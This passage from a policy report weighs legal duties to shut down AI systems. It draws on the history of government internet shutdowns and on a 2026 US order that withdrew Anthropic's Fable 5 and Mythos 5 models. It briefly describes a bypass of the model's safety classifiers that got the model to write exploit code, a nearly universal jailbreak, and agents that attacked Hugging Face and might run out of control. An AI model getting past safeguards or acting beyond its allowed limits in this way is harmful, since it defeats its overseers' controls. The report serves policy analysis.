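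The accidents give some idea of how much a wrongful stop could cost. The invented $20 billion is somewhat more than the estimated worldwide cost of the CrowdStrike failure and 30 to 40 times the estimated American loss from the AWS outage. Parametrix (2026), working with the non-profit Cyber Monitoring Centre, estimated that losing AWS's Dublin region for 24 hours would cost British companies £1 billion in revenue, not counting any effect on their customers. A $20 billion loss would probably require an outage that affected several regions, lasted several days or involved more than one provider.

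An attacker could make a shutdown more damaging by choosing when it happens. The worst part of the AWS outage came during the American night, which reduced the damage. A hostile government might stop AI services during a military crisis, or just before a cyberattack on companies that rely on AI to detect intruders. Insurers offer little help with this risk so far. In a briefing for the first half of 2026, CyberCube was still calling on risk modellers to begin accounting for AI, including shared dependence on computing, cloud and AI model providers.

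Averages also treat ten losses of $100 billion as equal to one of $1 trillion. Many people would accept a higher average loss to avoid the single larger one, particularly if it involved deaths or could not be repaired, and this favours the duty. A mass shutdown in wartime could be a disaster of the same kind, which counts against the duty.

Lawmakers partly control one input, which is how much a single order can stop. If each order could reach only one customer, and one mistaken order a year cost $50 million, the benefit under the original 0.1% figure would be 20 times the cost of the mistakes.

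## What happens when governments can order networks shut off?

How much harm a shutdown duty would do depends largely on how often officials would use the power, and for what. No AI law has yet produced evidence on either question. The closest evidence comes from internet shutdowns, in which a government deliberately cuts or cripples people's connections. The digital rights group Access Now counted 80 shutdowns in 28 countries in 2016, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026), and 313 in 52 countries in 2025. York (2026) writes in *Digital Hopes, Real Power* that authorities now treat shutdowns, which were once rare, as a standard response to political tension.

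### How a government cuts people off

Governments rarely do the cutting themselves. They instruct the companies that run the networks, which have four main ways to comply:

| Method | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing routes | Stops telling other networks how to reach its addresses, so its customers vanish from the global internet | Egypt, 2011 |
| Disabling mobile data | Turns off internet service on mobile phones in a chosen area | Rajasthan, India, 2021 |
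| Slowing traffic | Leaves the connection on but makes it too slow to use | Togo, from 9 a.m. to midnight daily, July to September 2025 |
| Blocking services | Refuses to carry traffic to particular apps or websites | Kenya, Telegram during school exams, 2023 to 2025 |

Slowing is the hardest to prove, because users can easily mistake it for a fault.

All four are easier where few companies connect a country to the outside world, because the government may need to contact only a handful of them. They are easier still where the state owns or controls those links. In Tripoli in May 2025, six major carriers cut the internet when protests broke out against the Libyan government, according to Access Now's annual report, *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026). A country with hundreds of independent operators and many international links is much harder to disconnect.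 Cloud computing is closer to the concentrated case, since two companies hold most of the British market.

### Egypt, January 2011

Egypt's shutdown became the model for later ones. Shortly after midnight on 28 January 2011, three days into mass protests against President Hosni Mubarak, the country's main internet providers withdrew about 3,500 routes. Renesys, an American company that monitored internet routes, recorded five large providers disappearing over about 13 minutes and suggested that somebody had phoned them in turn.

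Vodafone said that the authorities had instructed all mobile operators to suspend service in selected areas, and that Egyptian law obliged it to comply. Egypt's 2003 telecoms law let the state take control of networks for reasons of national security, a term broad enough to cover a protest. The government then used the same control to make the mobile companies send their customers pro-government text messages, over Vodafone's objections.

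One provider, Noor Group, whose customers included the stock exchange, stayed online until 31 January. Service returned on 2 February, after five and a half days, and Mubarak resigned on 11 February.

Courts considered Mubarak's shutdown order only after he had lost power. That May, a court fined him and two of his former ministers 540 million Egyptian pounds, about $90 million, but another court overturned the fine in 2018.

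### Iran's domestic network

Cutting the internet normally harms the government too, because banks, ministries and hospitals depend on it. Iran has spent more than a decade reducing that harm. Its National Information Network carries domestic services on servers inside the country, so the state can cut foreign connections while local banking and government websites keep running. In November 2019, during protests over fuel prices, the authorities took about a day to disconnect most of the country and kept it disconnected for around a week.

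The shutdowns have since become longer. Iran cut connections again in June 2025, during its war with Israel, and in January 2026, when mass protests broke out. Rosson and Anthonio write that the January shutdown helped hide killings. By 12 February, a US-based rights group had confirmed 7,002 deaths in the unrest.

On 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel attacked, Iran began another nationwide internet blackout. It lasted 88 days, according to Amjadi's *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Activity in Iran Recovered Above 75% of Baseline During Shutdown* (2026), internet traffic stayed below 1% of earlier levels for much of that time and had recovered to only 40% of its 2026 peak by 26 May, the day restrictions eased.

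Some people can buy or otherwise obtain an exemption from a shutdown. Gooya News (2026) describes "Internet Pro", an unrestricted service for selected groups, which one Iranian said cost about ten times as much as an ordinary connection. Such exemptions protect the people most able to object to a shutdown, which makes the shutdown easier to continue.

Iran's system is vulnerable to any connection that the state does not control. On 30 September 2026 a deputy communications minister said that if the satellite service Starlink spread widely, the government could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the country's electricity instead (Digital Impact Lab (2026), in *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*). Other governments have tried to block such connections by confiscating or jamming satellite equipment. Access Now recorded 14 shutdowns of this kind in seven countries in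 2025, up from four the year before.

If an AI system moved to machines beyond a provider's control, officials would be in a similar position. Once the targeted measure stopped working, they would be under pressure to use a broader one.

### India's written rules

India is the best test of whether a democracy with courts and published rules does better than the authoritarian governments of Iran and Egypt did. Human Rights Watch calls denying internet access "a default policing tactic" in India.

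Before 2017, local magistrates usually ordered shutdowns under a general power to prevent disorder. The Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services Rules of 2017 moved the decision up and added a review:

- The home secretary of the national or state government gives the order, on grounds of "public emergency" or "public safety", which the rules do not define.
- In unavoidable circumstances a senior official may act instead, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours.
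- A committee reviews each order within five working days. All its members are senior government officials.

The main court test came from Kashmir, where the national government cut communications on 4 August 2019, the day before it ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, asked the Supreme Court to intervene. In January 2020 the court ruled that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet. It also held that internet suspensions had to be proportionate and could not be indefinite, and that officials had to publish their orders and review them every seven days. A later amendment capped each order at 15 days.

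Five months after the shutdown began, the court told officials to review their own orders but did not restore anyone's connection. Slow mobile internet returned to Kashmir that month, but full-speed service did not return until February 2021.

Compliance elsewhere has been patchy. In Rajasthan in September 2021, district magistrates and divisional commissioners announced mobile shutdowns to stop cheating in a teachers' exam, and several other districts cut service without notice. That December, a parliamentary committee found that neither the telecoms department nor the home ministry kept records of the shutdowns that states ordered.

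Officials could easily get around the ban on indefinite shutdowns by repeatedly renewing short ones. In May 2023, after ethnic violence broke out in the state of Manipur, the government cut mobile and fixed-line internet for weeks. *Complete Petition in Chongtham Victor Singh Anr Vs State of Manipur* (2023), which asked the Supreme Court to intervene, attached state orders dated 12, 17 and 26 May, each of which could formally meet the time limit while the shutdown continued.

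Officials justify shutdowns as impartial responses to threats. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, compared the locations of shutdowns in India with patterns of political support and found results consistent with governments targeting their opponents. UC Davis' *Recent PhD Marika Miner publishes on internet shutdowns in India* adds that blackouts did not follow security threats evenly. Such a pattern cannot establish the motive behind any single order, but a review committee of the government's own officials is poorly placed to detect the pattern.

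The rules may still have done some good. Access Now counted 116 shutdowns in India in 2023 and 65 in 2025, and publishing the orders lets journalists and lawyers challenge them. Elsewhere, authorities admitted to only a third of protest-related shutdowns.

### How the uses have widened

Access Now sorts shutdowns by what was happening at the time, which is more informative than the reason a government gives, if it gives one. Four of the contexts in its 2025 count are:

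| Context | Shutdowns | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 125 | 14 |
| Protests and political instability | 64 | 19 |
| Elections | 12 | 8 |
| School exams | 11 | 6 |

Some shutdowns belong to two groups, such as the six that took place during elections and also involved protests. Myanmar had the most shutdowns (95), followed by India (65), Pakistan (20), Russia (19) and Iran (11). Access Now's *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) reports that officials tied many of Russia's disruptions to alleged drone threats.

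Governments usually justify shutdown powers by pointing to emergencies, but some also use them for exams. In 2025, Iraq shut down the internet during six exam periods, with 36 nationwide cuts and 16 more in the Kurdistan region. Sudan cut mobile internet for exams during a civil war. Syria did so under Bashar al-Assad, and the government that replaced him continued the practice.

Papua New Guinea's case is smaller but more relevant to the worry about vague legal triggers. In March 2025, its police minister blocked Facebook for two days under a national security law meant to combat terrorism and cybercrime, citing misinformation and pornography. Officials called the block a test. It coincided with the prime minister's scheduled court appearance in a corruption case.

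These counts have limits because Access Now campaigns against shutdowns and defines them broadly. Its 2025 list includes Lithuania's blocking of two Russian social networks under EU sanctions, and TikTok's 14 hours offline in the United States that January under a law the Supreme Court had upheld. It also includes shutdowns by armed groups and foreign forces. Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025* recorded 916 shutdowns over seven years, barely more than the 906 that Access Now found in the last three of those years.

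Access Now and the Internet Society both suggest that a government that has shut down the internet once tends to do it again. Access Now found only 23 offenders that had shut it down in just one calendar year between 2016 and 2024. India accounts for nearly half of the Internet Society's list.

Most shutdowns are short, but some continue indefinitely. The Internet Society found that 71% lasted a day or less and 95% ended within 30 days. Yet 75 of the shutdowns Access Now recorded continued from 2025 into 2026, and *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that indefinite shutdowns are increasing every year. In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council called on countries to stop shutdowns (Internet Society, 2026), but international condemnation has not reversed the trend.

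### Do shutdowns reduce violence or protest?

Governments that order a shutdown usually say it will keep people safe. That claim is hard to test because officials cut the internet where they already expect trouble. If violence follows, the shutdown may have caused it, or officials may have correctly predicted it.

Rydzak's *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019) is the best-known attempt to measure how shutdowns affect protest. He combined daily records of thousands of protests in India's 36 states and territories in 2016 with the timing and location of shutdowns. Violent protest rose much more under a shutdown than peaceful protest, for which the effects were inconsistent. He argues in ThePrint's *From Sri Lanka to Kashmir, shutting down social media actually fuels more violence* that a peaceful march needs more coordination than a riot, so people who lose their means of organising turn to tactics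 that need less. The study covers only one year, and its state-level data cannot distinguish a troubled town from a quiet one nearby.

*A cork or a faucet?* (Belenkov and Sedashov, 2025) analyzed smaller areas over a longer period. Using data from 2016 to 2022, it tested whether a shutdown in an Indian district changed the expected number of protests there the next day. Where the effect was statistically significant, the number rose. But the study had no attendance figures, so shutdowns might have replaced a few large protests with many small ones and reduced total turnout, which police might consider a success.

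Other evidence is more favourable to governments' case. In *Online speech and communal conflict*, Schutte, Karell and Barrett (2025) studied 22.4 million posts from Koo, a social network popular with Hindu nationalists, and 99 attacks on Muslims and Christians in ten Indian states. More attacks followed when more posts used a slogan associated with Hindu nationalism, but this link disappeared during internet outages. Officials may order shutdowns because they expect violence, so the researchers excluded shutdowns that the authorities had justified by communal tension.

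Their result does not establish that shutdowns prevent attacks overall, because shutting off the network would have removed calming messages along with inflammatory ones. Posts invoking Kabir, a saint associated with religious harmony, preceded fewer attacks, and that link also disappeared during outages.

Studies of other countries also conflict. Rydzak (2020) found that shutdowns backfired on several African governments. Egypt's blackout scattered protesters from Tahrir Square into neighbourhoods across Cairo, where security forces could not contain them. But *A Comparative Study of Online Disinformation and Offline Protests* (Ruohonen, 2021) found that shutdowns and government monitoring of social media tended to coincide with fewer protests in a sample of European countries, although its results for 125 countries worldwide were mixed. Few European governments have cut off their own citizens'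 internet access, so the European finding on shutdowns probably depends on a small number of cases.

Shutdowns may be better at hiding violence than at preventing it. *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution* (2025) found that images of the death of one student, Abu Sayeed, did more to bring people onto the streets during the 2024 uprising than the many deaths during the later curfew and internet shutdown, when pictures were harder to share.

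The evidence is too weak to show that network shutdowns always make violence worse, and even weaker that they protect the public. Governments have kept using them without resolving the question. The success of an AI shutdown would be easier to check, because investigators can see whether a particular system stopped, but it could be just as hard to establish whether stopping it prevented any harm.

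### What shutdowns cost

Most published estimates of what shutdowns cost come from a formula. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published the best-known version in 2016. It multiplies a country's daily output by the digital economy's share and by the length of the shutdown, adjusts for how many people lost service, and adds a multiplier for knock-on effects. West estimated that 81 shutdowns over 12 months had cost at least $2.4 billion. The method is quick and transparent, but it relies on assumptions about the damage and doesn't measure what actually happened.

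The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, used a narrower method to estimate the cost of Egypt's 2011 internet shutdown. It counted lost revenue from telecoms and internet services, and put the direct cost at $18 million a day, or about $90 million in all. That leaves out losses in tourism, at call centres and at shops that could not process payments.

*Free Discontinuity Regression* (Gunsilius and Van Dijcke, 2023) directly measured the damage from the Rajasthan exam shutdown. It used location signals from 3.8 million phones on four Sundays in September 2021, the last of which was exam day. Officials cut mobile internet from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. that day, affecting an estimated 25 million people. Some apps stored a phone's satellite position and sent it later, so the data still included some movement during the blackout.

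The researchers counted the signals within 150 metres of about 108,000 shops and other businesses, then compared areas on either side of the shutdown's boundary. Activity fell by about 35% in the east of the state. Because movement overstates changes in economic output, they estimated the loss of output at 25% or more, compared with roughly 16% in the earlier formula-based estimates. They found no sign of a rebound the next day.

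This is better evidence than a formula, but it covers one Sunday in one state, and the shutdown interrupted most of the signal the measurement relied on. If the phones that kept storing their positions belonged to unusual customers, the estimate could be too high or too low.

Egypt's economy produced roughly $600 million a day in 2011. A loss of 25% would have been $150 million a day, about eight times the OECD's figure. Egypt was much less dependent on mobile payments than Rajasthan was ten years later, so the true loss was probably well below $150 million. The gap mainly shows how much an estimate depends on what it counts, and any attempt to estimate the cost of mistakenly shutting down a data centre has the same problem.

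Shutdowns can also unintentionally cut people off. When Cameroon restricted its internet in 2025, the neighbouring Central African Republic, which depends on links through Cameroon, also lost service.

### Emergency powers in the United States

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the US president close radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. An amendment passed in early 1942 extended the power to wire communications, but only during a war or a threat of war. No president has used the section against the internet, and no court has ruled on whether it covers the internet. Applying it to a data centre that runs AI would stretch the wording further than applying it to the internet.

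In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed a more specific power. Their bill would have let the president declare a national cyber emergency and impose measures on critical infrastructure operators for 30 days at a time, using the least disruptive means feasible. Critics called it an "internet kill switch". The sponsors replied that it was narrower than section 706. Lieberman weakened that defence by saying on television that China could disconnect parts of its internet in wartime and that America needed to be able to do the same.

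Seven months later, Egypt's government demonstrated the danger by blacking out the internet. In February 2011 the senators introduced a new version with added safeguards. It stated that no federal official had authority to shut down the internet, and it gave companies more access to the courts. Neither bill reached a vote in the full Senate.

A narrower procedure already existed, and few people knew of it. In July 2005, after bombers attacked London's transport network, authorities in New York cut mobile service in several road tunnels, fearing that somebody might set off a bomb by phone. The confusion that followed led the federal government and phone companies to agree Standard Operating Procedure 303 in 2006. It works roughly as follows:

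1. A state homeland security official, or the federal Department of Homeland Security, asks for a cut-off in a particular area.
2. A federal coordinating centre asks the official a series of questions to check that the request is genuine and necessary.
3. The centre tells the carriers in that area to cut service.
4. Before service returns, the centre asks a similar series of questions.

Standard Operating Procedure 303, the federal procedure for shutting down cell service in an emergency, is the closest existing American model for a channel for ordering AI shutdowns. It sets out a single point of contact, an identity check and a procedure for restoring service in more detail than any of the AI proposals. But the government has never published the questions used to decide whether a shutdown is necessary, or the conditions for approving a request. When EPIC sued for the document, the Department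 of Homeland Security argued that publication would let criminals impersonate the officials involved, and in 2015 an appeals court allowed it to withhold most of the text. The risk of forged orders is real, but it is a better reason to hide passwords and contact details than to hide the conditions for cutting people off.

The best-known American cut-off bypassed that procedure. On 11 August 2011, San Francisco's BART rail system expected a protest over a fatal shooting by its police. BART owned the equipment that carried mobile signals underground, so it cut the power to that equipment in several downtown stations for about three hours. Passengers lost the ability to call emergency services, and the protest never took place. A data centre landlord that controls the electricity can likewise act without asking the companies that provide the service.

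That December, BART adopted a policy limiting cut-offs to extraordinary circumstances, such as strong evidence of imminent unlawful activity that threatened safety. The FCC asked for public comments in 2012 but did not adopt rules. California went further in 2013 with a law that generally requires a court order before a government agency interrupts communications for public safety reasons. In an emergency, the agency must apply for the order within six hours of the cut-off.

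### How far the comparison goes

Many governments order internet shutdowns to silence their populations, and stopping one company's AI workload would do much less to achieve that. Most shutdowns also happen in countries where the government could give the order even without a law authorizing it. The figures for Myanmar or Iran are therefore not a forecast for Britain or the United States, where the relevant record consists of a few cases such as BART.

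Governments could still use a power to shut down AI for censorship. A power to close a whole data centre, as in the British clause, would also cut off the news sites and messaging services hosted there. Hundreds of millions of people now get information from AI systems, so a government might want to silence one during an election for the same reasons it blocks Facebook. Such censorship would be harder to detect if the order barred the recipient from revealing it.

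India's experience also complicates the case for narrow orders. Cutting off a single district disrupts less than cutting off a country, and local shutdowns there became so easy for officials to order, despite the harm to residents, that they turned into a routine response to exams. If each order under a shutdown duty stopped only one customer, each mistake would do less damage, but officials might give far more orders. In the invented example where a duty brought an average benefit of $1 billion a year and each mistaken order cost $50 million, 20 mistakes a year would cancel the benefit. Indian authorities ordered more than three times that many shutdowns in 2025.

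Courts have mostly reviewed shutdowns too late to stop them. West Africa's regional court declared Senegal's 2023 shutdowns unlawful in 2025. Most network shutdowns end within a day, so an appeal can seldom stop one in progress, though it can lead to punishment for a bad order or deter the next one. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the same problem, because asking the Secretary to reconsider would not suspend an order.

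## What happened when AI and cloud services were cut off?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two most capable AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer. This is the closest case so far to a shutdown order for AI, although the order went to a developer, not a compute provider, and officials feared misuse rather than loss of control. Officials still had to judge the danger quickly, and the company had to act on their judgement within hours.

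### A day from warning to shutdown

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's own accounts give most of the sequence, in Washington time:

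- **11 June, evening.** Amazon, which both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.
- **12 June, 1 p.m.** After hours of talks, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company.
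- **12 June, 5:21 p.m.** A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic.
- **12 June, about 10 p.m.** Users lost access to Fable.
- **26 June.** The government let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 again, as Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported. Fable 5 stayed off.
- **30 June.** The government lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

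The cutoff came less than five hours after the letter. The technical step took little time because Anthropic only had to stop answering requests. Officials had spent longer trying to persuade the company to act voluntarily.

### How dangerous was the flaw?

Lutnick's letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report on its text carried by News Times (2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found the flaw and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Other officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the flaw. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

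Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find weaknesses in software, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same weaknesses, and that all eight models Anthropic tested, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could write the same code. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in it.

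A better argument for the government is that a broader bypass might have come next. Because Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, such a bypass could have given the public access to Mythos' much stronger hacking abilities. The Stack reports that a senior tester at Britain's AI Security Institute had said days earlier that its team had made "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak", one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said that no tester had yet completed one, which is consistent with the tester's remark. Officials have not said publicly that this was their concern.

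On the public evidence, the order was probably an overreaction. Anthropic says that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre later examined both the original safeguards and a revised set, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The shutdown did lead to a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. But the government left several models on the market that could do what had alarmed officials.

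### Export law as an off switch

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires one company to have a licence for a particular export. It had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions behind the letter. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

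The second provision fits poorly because the order applied to every foreign national, including those of allied countries. A more basic problem is that using a model over the internet may not count as an export at all. The user sends a prompt and receives an answer, and the model weights never leave Anthropic's control. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, apparently because it had concluded that existing law did not cover it.

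The department could reply that a foreign company might send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers, so access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because people can also laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the export rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic, calling the legal framework plausible on its face, partly because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology.

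No court has settled the question. If the department is right, it may already be able to order any American cloud company to stop serving an AI model to foreigners, without a shutdown law and without having to show that anything has gone wrong.

### Why a rule about nationality stopped everyone

The order covered foreign nationals both abroad and in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, so blocking other countries' internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and because the order took effect immediately, it could comply only by cutting off access for everyone.

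Business customers made the task even harder, because a company that builds Fable into its own software sends requests on behalf of staff and users whom Anthropic never sees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised such companies to find every internal tool that called the models, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically.

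A compute provider ordered to stop a named model would have the same trouble, and might have to cut off every customer who could be running it.

A narrower order was possible. The letter of 26 June exempted a list of named institutions and their foreign employees, and Anthropic could apply the exemption easily because it knew who those customers were. Officials and the company took two weeks to agree on it.

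### Three lost weeks, and no ruling

Nobody outside the Commerce Department had to approve the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that an is-informed letter, unlike a licence, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reports. He said the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call." The letter came about 20 hours after Amazon's call, which left little time for such an evaluation.

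On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his legal authority, his evidence and the criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). One of them, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the following month. His bill would have given Anthropic a formal way to appeal. It might not have allowed the order at all, because a bypass that researchers found and nobody was known to have used for harm would be hard to fit into any of the bill's four kinds of covered incident. But the bill would not repeal the export powers, so officials could use whichever law had fewer conditions.

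The only known court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, a Californian customer that makes software for lawyers and has developers in Canada. It sued on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. That claim is hard to accept in full, because Fable had been available for three days and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working throughout. Legion dropped the case after access returned. One of its lawyers said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

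For other customers, the cutoff was more than an inconvenience. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models for dangers, so an order meant to improve safety interrupted safety work. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals had been using Fable, but he did not indicate that patients had been harmed. Cutting off a model that customers had relied on for a year would do far more harm than cutting off a three-day-old model with a close substitute.

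Anthropic complied but objected. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order met none of those standards. The Commerce Department's spokesman pointed to how quickly the department had resolved the matter.

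Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on rules for future models, and that Lutnick can reimpose the controls if the company falls short. One person familiar with the Anthropic order told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June only to partners whose names it had shared with the government.

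### When cloud companies cut off their own customers

Four earlier cases involved large cloud companies, which a shutdown duty would cover more directly.

| Customer | Who decided | Ground | What stopped | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parler, January 2021 | AWS | Posts encouraging violence | The whole social network | A judge refused to restore service; Parler found another host |
| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | Disputed | US sanctions | One man's email | Microsoft corrected its account of events |
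| Nayara Energy, July 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions | Company email and other office services | Nayara sued; Microsoft restored service within days |
| Israeli military intelligence unit, September 2025 | Microsoft | Ban on mass surveillance of civilians | Selected storage and AI services | Microsoft kept the restriction |

**Parler** was a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, AWS told Parler that it had reported 98 posts clearly encouraging violence and that Parler was not removing such posts effectively. AWS gave little more than a day's notice before suspending the account, though Parler argued that its contract entitled it to 30 days. A federal judge declined to order AWS to restore the service, and Parler stayed largely offline for about five weeks. AWS acted on real breaches, but the suspension also cut off millions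 of users who had broken no rule, because AWS could shut down the whole network but could not remove individual posts.

The **International Criminal Court** case involved a single mailbox. After the United States sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, over its arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, he lost access to his email, which Microsoft hosted. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court had made the decision to disconnect him. Chavez (2026), in *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm*, writes that the company later corrected this statement as inaccurate, after reporting indicated that it had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose service entirely.

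**Nayara Energy** runs one of India's largest oil refineries, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns almost half of the company. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within days Microsoft suspended its services. Nayara told the Delhi High Court that no American or Indian law required this. Microsoft restored the services before the end of July. It may have gone further than the law required because a mistaken suspension seemed less risky than a breach of sanctions.

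Microsoft's dealings with Israel's Unit 8200 show that a provider can cut off specific services but still be slow to notice a problem. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. An earlier review commissioned by Microsoft had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking Microsoft's terms. After the report, the company checked its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found support for parts of the reporting. On 25 September it disabled particular subscriptions and left the military's other services running.

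### European fears of an American switch

These cases, especially the Fable order, changed how Europeans talk about American technology. Nolan reports that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said others can unplug any infrastructure they control. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reports that leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed exempting "trusted partners" from the order at a summit days after it was issued. The National (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, argued there that safe access to the best models was in both sides' interest.

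Also in June, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said one aim of a new package of laws was to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems. The package would sort cloud and AI services into four levels, from services that merely run in Europe to those with a supply chain free of foreign interference. Government agencies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work.

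Chavez doubts that this will achieve its aim, because a European-owned service may still depend on American chips, models and updates. To reassure customers in other ways, Microsoft will keep a copy of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if a government forces it to stop service, and AWS has set up a European cloud run by EU residents. Chavez writes that such arrangements can slow a cutoff but not prevent it, because a sanctions order overrides any contract. They would also slow an American order to stop a dangerous AI system on those machines.

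Chavez proposes that the United States commit to cutting off an ally only for listed reasons, such as diverting technology or stealing model weights. It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and would state which legal power it was using. Complete cutoffs would be a last resort, and essential services such as health care would keep running. An order against a whole model would have to take the narrowest form that met the concern. He would begin with agreements attached to a US programme for exporting AI, then put the terms into law.

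Chavez's requirement that an order take the narrowest form would have exposed the Fable order's main defect. But he also allows a faster procedure for emergencies, and officials would surely have called the Fable order an emergency. His best precedent is the United States' 2007 commitment to build future GPS satellites without the ability to degrade the civilian signal, which went further than a promise not to use that ability. Allies could trust the commitment because the capability would no longer exist, whereas a shutdown duty would guarantee that providers could cut off service.

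The loss of trust may also affect safety. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that the British institute did not get to test Anthropic's next restricted model before its September release, although similar American organisations did. If foreign testers see less of the most capable models, other governments will know less about when to stop one.

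### The Pentagon's objection to a supplier with influence

The US government has treated a supplier's control over AI as a danger. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company, worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, refused contract terms that would have let the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, a November 2026 note by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August a court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case,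 and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

A shutdown duty would require companies to keep the kind of influence that the Pentagon objects to. The Pentagon fears a company that acts against the government's wishes, while a shutdown duty concerns a company that obeys an order, so the two positions do not strictly contradict each other. But the same engineers and software would carry out both kinds of stop. Unless lawmakers exempted military systems, a company's compliance with the duty could be used as evidence that it was an unsafe supplier.

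The ruling also strengthens the Europeans' case. If an American supplier's influence over a model is a risk to the American military, a European government has at least as much reason to worry, since it depends on the supplier's government as well as the supplier.

Customers leave when they stop trusting a supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that government actions and attitudes towards it could reduce its revenue, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

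### Speed, mistakes and the customers who left

Companies stop services much faster than they restore them. Anthropic cut off Fable in under five hours and needed more than 18 days to bring it back. But five hours is slow in an emergency. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have taken hundreds more actions in that time. A company might act faster against a runaway agent, because it would have less reason to argue than it did over a disputed flaw.

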